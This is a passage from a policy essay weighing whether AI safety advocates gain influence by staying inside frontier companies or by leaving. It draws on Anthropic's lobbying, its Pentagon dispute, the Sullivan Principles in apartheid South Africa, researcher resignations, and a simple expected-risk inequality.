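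Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply. Cimino described the draft as a partial translation of the June proposal, which a few congressional offices had wanted to see in legislative form. He said Anthropic would revise the preemption section to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended the role of the courts as a protection against abuse but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever used the power.

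Cimino had compared the court procedure to American rules on urgent workplace dangers, but Mowshowitz pointed out that under those rules officials can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. An AI catastrophe might also be irreversible, so he wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards.

In his December post, Amodei accepted responsibility for two mistakes: Anthropic had made the text look like a complete bill, and the preemption section was too broad. He said he hadn't read the text, because it was a quick attempt to be useful and not a serious push to pass a law. He still defended the use of courts, arguing that officials who can block a model at will may become lax, while those who have to justify their decisions tend to be more rigorous. He also argued that a developer's experience of releasing models helps it foresee such effects.

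This is a reasonable argument, but Amodei gave no example, and his own preferred model counts against it. In June he wanted AI regulated the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aviation. The agency can refuse to certify an aircraft or ground a whole fleet without first going to court. He also insisted in December that Anthropic advocates the same policies in private as in public. The leaked text was plainly weaker on evaluators than the June essay. Haste could explain the difference as well as self-interest could, but either way Anthropic used its access to give Congress a weaker proposal than the one it had published.

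### The evaluator bill that Google and OpenAI opposed

In Massachusetts, Anthropic took a stronger position than its rivals. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that a state Senate proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models' catastrophic risks. That is three times as often as in Illinois, and the evaluators would judge the risks themselves instead of only checking whether a company had kept its promises.

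Anthropic would also bear these costs, which makes its support more convincing than a statement of principle. But its costs may be lower than its rivals' if it already works closely with outside evaluators. According to Stanciuc, the leaked draft would have overridden state laws on third-party evaluation, so it could have cancelled the Massachusetts rules that Anthropic was supporting. The promised revision would leave more room for those rules.

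Support from one frontier company has not been enough in Washington. Terry (December 2026) described a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Money may help more than arguments. Amodei says that Anthropic paid for efforts to counter Leading the Future, a political fundraising group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A company without large revenues could not have paid for these efforts, but the AI industry's revenues also funded the opposing campaign.

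### What happened when Anthropic set terms for the Pentagon

Anthropic should have had its most direct leverage over a customer. It tried to make its supply of Claude to the Pentagon conditional on assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation also threatened Anthropic's business with defence contractors.

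The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes two designations under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

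AI companies mostly lacked the conditions that gave nuclear suppliers influence. Taiwan could not replace American reactor fuel, whereas the Pentagon could buy models from several companies. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. OpenAI said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the company accepted the Pentagon's demand to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic's stand may have made it harder for OpenAI to sign without any stated limits, but it did not give Anthropic control over what the military does.

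The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. An AI supplier needs some such ability to enforce conditions, so a customer that fears interference may treat that leverage as a reason to exclude the supplier.

The dispute also shows that a company can succeed commercially without gaining political influence. *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, July 2026) called the company both the most valuable start-up in the world and the most isolated frontier developer. For example, it was the only one that declined to sign an open letter against restrictions on models whose weights anyone can download. Amodei thinks that parts of the government were hostile partly because Anthropic had pushed for state regulation. If so, the company lost some of its access by using it to seek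 stricter rules.

### Did Anthropic shape the White House Accord?

Four days after the appeals court ruled against it, Anthropic joined other companies in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The White House has since set deadlines for the accord's voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

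Earlier in September, Amodei had asked for internal risk assessments and outside scrutiny, so the accord partly matches what Anthropic wanted. But it leaves out his more demanding proposals. The announced deadlines neither require a company to wait before using a new model for AI research nor let the government stop a release. One would expect this if every signatory had to agree, including companies that had never asked for such rules.

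The states and the summer's rogue AI incidents may have contributed as much to the accord as Anthropic did. Most of the signatories already faced the expense of audits under Illinois's requirement, and the accord only brought it forward. The White House has not published earlier drafts, so nobody outside the talks can say who proposed which term.

The January standards will be easier to interpret. Illinois requires audits but, judging by its published summaries, nothing as intrusive as the employee-level access that Anthropic wants evaluators to have. If the standards include such access, that will be good evidence that Anthropic influenced them.

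## Does staying out or leaving carry influence of its own?

Frontier companies helped to write several AI laws, but so did advocacy groups that build no models. To show that taking part increases influence, we therefore need to know how much influence the same people would have had if they had stayed out or left. People who leave lose access, but they may gain public attention and deprive the organisation of skills it needs. Apartheid South Africa is a useful test because one campaigner, Leon Sullivan, spent ten years trying to change companies that stayed there and then told them all to leave. Several AI researchers had to make a similar choice in 2026.

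### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Leaving hurts the organisation but doesn't show managers what to fix. People who stay can explain what is wrong, but managers can ignore them.

Critics inside a company have more influence when managers believe they might leave. Suppose a safety measure would cost a company $1 million, and losing a researcher who supports it would cost $4 million. If managers see a 10% chance that she will resign if they reject the measure, ignoring her costs $0.4 million on average, so they ignore her. If they see a 50% chance, ignoring her costs $2 million on average, so they adopt the measure. She gets her way without resigning, but only because managers believe she might. If they learn that she would stay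 regardless, she can influence them only through her arguments.

Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. The people who care most about quality are often the first to go, which leaves the organisation with fewer critics. When an organisation can harm everyone, its members may also stay because they fear it would behave worse without them, and they then find it harder to leave as it becomes more dangerous.

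### When a vote works better than selling

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compared the two options for shareholders of a polluting company. In their model, the company can prevent harm worth h by spending d, so society gains from a clean-up if h is greater than d. Each investor gives other people's welfare a weight λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. An investor who owns a share s of the company votes for the clean-up if:

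λ × (h − (1 − s) × d) > s × d

An investor with a tiny share loses almost nothing from a clean-up, so even a slightly unselfish one votes for any clean-up that benefits society. If most investors are like this, a vote produces the best outcome.

Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with DuPont. In 1984 the company could have spent $19 million on incinerating a toxic chemical instead of letting it do about $350 million of damage through the Ohio River. A family that owned about 20% of the company would have lost $3.8 million from incineration, so it would have voted in favour only if it valued a dollar of benefit to other people at more than about 1.1 cents of its own money. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole stock market would have lost 19 cents. The calculation is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the family took part in DuPont's decision.

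In the model, selling shares generally works less well than voting because it acts only through the share price. A lower price may lead managers to clean up, but it also attracts investors who don't care about pollution. If 10% of investors sell, fewer than 10% of companies become clean. Selling does better than voting when most investors are completely selfish, since they would vote to pollute. Even then, it rarely produces the best outcome, and it can push companies into clean-ups that cost more than the harm they prevent.

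The result in favour of voice depends on the strong assumptions that shareholders get a binding vote, spread their money over many companies and agree on how much harm the pollution does. In a shorter account, *Exit vs. Voice*, the same economists concede that voice fails where one owner controls the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Facebook. They also think exit is better at changing what people care about, an effect their model leaves out.

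Few of these assumptions hold for a researcher at an AI company. She has no binding vote on whether the company trains its next model, and people disagree widely about the danger. If much of her wealth is in the company's shares, her incentives are closer to those of DuPont's largest owners than to the small investor's. The paper therefore supports staying where one has a vote, but offers little support for staying where one can only make suggestions.

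### What companies achieved by staying in South Africa

Sullivan, a Baptist minister and civil rights leader from Philadelphia, joined the board of General Motors in 1971. He pressed American companies to leave South Africa, where apartheid laws segregated people by race and denied Black citizens the vote. By 1975 he had persuaded none, according to The Harvard Crimson. In March 1977 he launched the Sullivan Principles, a voluntary code for companies that stayed. It called for desegregated workplaces, fair employment, equal pay for equal work, more training and promotion of Black workers, and help with housing, schools and health outside work. Twelve companies signed at first, and about 150 had signed at the code's peak.

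Signing had some practical results. The Christian Science Monitor's *US pullouts hurt anti-apartheid groups* reported that signatories had given $200 million to community projects since 1977. But the code reached few people. Schmidt, in *One Step--In the Wrong Direction*, counted 144 signatories in October 1981, out of about 350 American companies in South Africa. The signatories employed roughly 83,000 workers of all races, in a labour force of millions. Bernasek and Porter (1997), in *Private Pressure for Social Change in South Africa*, examined whether a sample of signatories had hired, paid and promoted nonwhite workers better, and judged the code's impact "modest at best".

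Black workers got more out of the code than these averages suggest. Webb (2023), in *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible*, draws on interviews with former workers and trade unionists to describe how staff at companies such as Ford and Colgate-Palmolive used the code's promises to press their employers. The South African government began to recognise Black unions in 1979, partly because industry needed skilled workers. The code did not ask companies to recognise them until 1984. Webb concludes that the code and the government's union reform did little to threaten the most entrenched parts of apartheid, but gave workers experience and political skills that helped them later.

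The code may also have influenced American law. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Sullivan Principles* links it to legislation against segregation by American companies, which Congress passed over President Ronald Reagan's veto. As with AI safety frameworks in California, companies had shown they could work under the rules before legislators made them compulsory.

### Why Sullivan gave up on the code

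Sullivan gave the South African government until 31 May 1987 to end apartheid. Three days after the deadline, he called on the nearly 200 remaining American companies to leave within nine months and asked the US government for a trade embargo. The Los Angeles Times article *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa* reported that he still considered the code a catalyst for change, but that "the main pillars of apartheid still remain". Companies could change conditions in their own workplaces, such as by desegregating canteens, but not the laws that denied their workers the vote.

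The Reagan administration and the companies replied that staying was the best hope for change. Allan Murray, Mobil's chief executive, promised to carry out the Sullivan Principles without Sullivan. Webb found that ten years earlier, Mobil's president had warned Sullivan that interfering in another country's affairs would invite a confrontation between governments. By 1987, Mobil's leaders were much more willing to accept the code, but it also gave them an argument for staying.

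Sullivan worried about how companies' leaving would affect Black employees, and he hoped that companies would sell to owners who supported equal opportunity. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the departures were causing a financial crisis for Black anti-apartheid groups that relied on corporate donations. More than 100 American companies had sold their South African subsidiaries in the 18 months before Sullivan's call, but a sale did not necessarily end the business. General Motors, for example, sold its operation to local managers, who kept assembling its cars.

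In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) found that the boycott also had little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. They studied action by legislators and shareholders against companies in South Africa, as well as voluntary departures by companies. They attributed the weak effect to how little business most of these companies did there.

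Withdrawing loans caused more visible damage. In 1985 Chase Manhattan stopped renewing short-term loans to South African borrowers, other banks followed, and the government suspended repayments on much of the country's foreign debt. Chase acted largely because it feared losing money, but the withdrawal still did damage because South Africa had few other lenders to turn to. Leaving hurts most when nobody else can replace whoever leaves, just as a nuclear supplier has the most leverage when its customer has no other source of fuel.

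Share prices also can't measure political effects. *Leon Sullivan's Call Strengthens the Anti-Apartheid Movement*, a June 1987 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that Sullivan's change of mind would unite the movement and make executives reconsider, because they respected him. Much of that respect came from his years on a corporate board. His call to leave may therefore have carried more weight than it would have in 1971, before he had given the companies a chance. Apartheid ended after negotiations that began in 1990, but resistance inside South Africa, the end of the Cold War and a weak economy all contributed, so the size of the boycott's contribution is unknown.

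### Bengio's appeal to AI researchers

On 8 October 2026 the news site Transformer published an open letter from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. Bengio (2026) told researchers at frontier companies that they should leave if they truly prioritised safety. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. But he argued that their safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He also did not expect governments to regulate in time.

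Bengio is persuasive about the limits of what insiders have achieved so far. But a researcher deciding whether to leave also needs to know whether she would achieve more elsewhere, and he gives little evidence on that beyond his own project. That project is LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He wrote that LawZero and similar groups lacked time and people, so he has an interest in recruiting the researchers he was addressing. LawZero also builds AI, so he was asking them to stay out of frontier companies, not to give up working on the technology.

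### What the resignations changed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he thought they were too focused on beating each other. His warning was harder to dismiss as marketing because he gave up money by leaving. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, and pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value.

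Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, a nonprofit evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety. He doubted that politicians would act while outsiders couldn't see what was happening inside the companies, and he wanted to show that independent checks were possible. His exit was therefore partly a move to another source of influence, since METR can question a company's claims without owing it loyalty, though it still needs companies to give it access.

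Coxon's resignation received far more attention than earlier ones. Forlini (2026) reported that his post got more than 150 million views within two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's 2024 post resigning from OpenAI and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. All three warned about safety when they left a frontier company, so resigning can't explain why Coxon's post got at least 20 times as many views as either of the others.

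Lichtenberg suggests two other causes. By September most Americans opposed new data centres near their homes, so the public was more willing to listen to criticism of AI companies. Posts can also spread because others have already shared them, whether or not the claim is sound. Support from people who had not left was a third factor. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Coxon drew attention to the claim by leaving, but Hubinger could confirm it because he had stayed.

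The effect on policy is much less certain. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and British politicians had proposed a treaty and a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development, and later in September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill has not become law. Amodei published his first essay on slowing AI within a week of the resignation, but he cited the summer's security incidents as a reason. Coxon may have made it easier for politicians and executives to say publicly what they already thought, but no law or company decision can yet be traced to him. Forlini also criticised him for not telling people what to do about the danger, which left others to decide how to act on his resignation.

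It is also hard to compare the influence of leaving with that of speaking up from inside. The employees who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked for a specific policy without leaving their jobs. According to Lichtenberg, politicians reacted more quickly to one man's resignation than to the letter. But the letter and the incidents behind it had already made his warning more believable.

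### An outsider and two chief executives at the United Nations

On 23 September Bengio spoke to the UN Security Council at the same meeting as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, so speakers did not need to run a frontier company to take part. He had already briefed the Council a year earlier, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Although he is an outsider to the companies, his standing comes from decades of research that helped make the technology possible.

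The three speakers agreed about the danger. Amodei called for common testing standards and an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Bengio asked for more specific restrictions, including licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance and reports of all security incidents (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

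The executives seem to have had one advantage, because an admission by someone who profits from a product is more persuasive than the same charge from a critic. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, cited the companies' own warnings as proof that the world could not leave safety to them. He promised to make control of AI central to Britain's leadership of the G20 in 2027. But neither the executives nor Bengio persuaded the American government, whose representative, Michael Kratsios, rejected any new global governance structure for AI.

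### The best case for staying

Outsiders can't warn about an unreleased model they don't know exists. Someone inside may see a dangerous result months before the public does, propose a fix, and find out whether the company adopts it. Benton complains that the frontier is invisible from outside, which is a reason to strengthen outside evaluators and, until that happens, for some careful people to stay inside. If everyone who shared Hubinger's view had left, nobody in a senior position at Anthropic could have confirmed what Coxon said.

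People who leave also affect who remains. Benton describes researchers who fear that "less conscientious people" would take their place. A company without internal critics might also cut corners that those critics would have noticed. A researcher who resigns trades the chance to raise many issues from inside for a single act of protest.

This case assumes that those who stay use their position. Bengio quotes Coxon describing colleagues who accepted the race as inevitable and kept their heads down. They may make their own work safer, but a manager who knows they will never leave has little reason to fear their disapproval. Sullivan's deadline suggests that it is better to decide in advance what has to change and by when. A company can do the same by stating publicly what would make it stop training.

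### How likely does influence have to be?

A simple inequality combines the chances of influence with the risk of taking part. Suppose a careful company wants a particular safety rule. Let:

- p be the chance of securing the rule if the company takes part,
- q be the chance of securing it if the company abstains,
- B be the risk that the rule removes, in percentage points,
- C be the risk that taking part adds, in percentage points.

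Taking part changes the total risk by C − p × B on average, and abstaining changes it by −q × B. Taking part is therefore worthwhile only if:

(p − q) × B > C

Taking part reduces risk on average, compared with abstaining, only if p > q + C ÷ B. Here p is a participating company's chance of securing the rule, q is an abstainer's chance, C is the risk added by taking part, and B is the risk removed by the rule. In an invented example, the rule removes 5 points of risk, taking part adds 0.5 points, and an abstainer has a 4% chance of securing the rule, so p must exceed 4% + 0.5 ÷ 5, or 14%. A company with a 20% chance would reduce the risk by 0.3 points on average by taking part, while one with a 10% chance would increase it by 0.2 points.

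Supporters of taking part can easily overlook q. The company gets no credit for rules that campaigners would have won anyway, and q is not always close to zero. Advocacy groups sponsored California's SB 53, and countries that renounced a weapon have sometimes helped produce a treaty. Leaving can also raise q if the people who leave become effective critics or evaluators. If they raise it from 4% to 8%, p has to exceed 18%.

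The condition also assumes that participating and abstaining lead to the same rule. A participant may settle for a weaker one, as critics feared when they read Anthropic's leaked bill. If the participant's rule removes 3 points of risk and the abstainer's removes 5, p has to exceed (0.5 + 0.04 × 5) ÷ 3, or about 23%.

### What if somebody else would take the place?

C includes only the risk that would not exist if the company stayed out. If an equally risky developer has a 50% chance of doing the same work instead, C falls from 0.5 to 0.25 points and p only has to exceed 9%. If the other developer is certain to do the work, C is zero.

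The replacement would also have its own political position, which changes q. The table keeps B at 5 points and uses invented values for the rest.

| Who would take the company's place | q | C | When taking part is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 4% | 0.5 | p above 14% |
| **An equally risky developer with no interest in the rule** | 4% | 0 | p above 4% |
| **An equally risky developer that also wants the rule** | 12% | 0 | p above 12% |
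| **A more careless developer that opposes the rule** | 2% | −0.2 | Always, since the company lowers the risk even if it never secures the rule |

Companies that say powerful AI is coming regardless have the last row in mind. Their argument is strong if true, but they have an interest in believing it. Replacement was nearly complete when General Motors sold its South African factories as a working business. If a frontier AI company closed, rivals could use its chips and trained staff, but absorbing them might take months, and some of the staff might follow Benton out of the industry. C would then be smaller than it first appears, but not zero.

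One researcher's influence and added risk are both tiny, but the same condition applies because only the ratio of C to B matters. An engineer whom the company could replace in a week adds almost no risk by staying, but she also has little leverage over her managers. A researcher with rare skills adds more risk if her work speeds up the next model, but her managers are more likely to take her complaints seriously, and her departure would slow the company more.

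Replacement also affects companies differently when they act together. Suppose five developers are so alike that if any one of them left, the other four would quickly do its work. Each developer's C is close to zero, but the five together may add several points of risk. If one developer left on its own, it would achieve almost nothing, but an agreement that bound all five to slow down could remove much of the danger, as long as no sixth developer was ready to take over.
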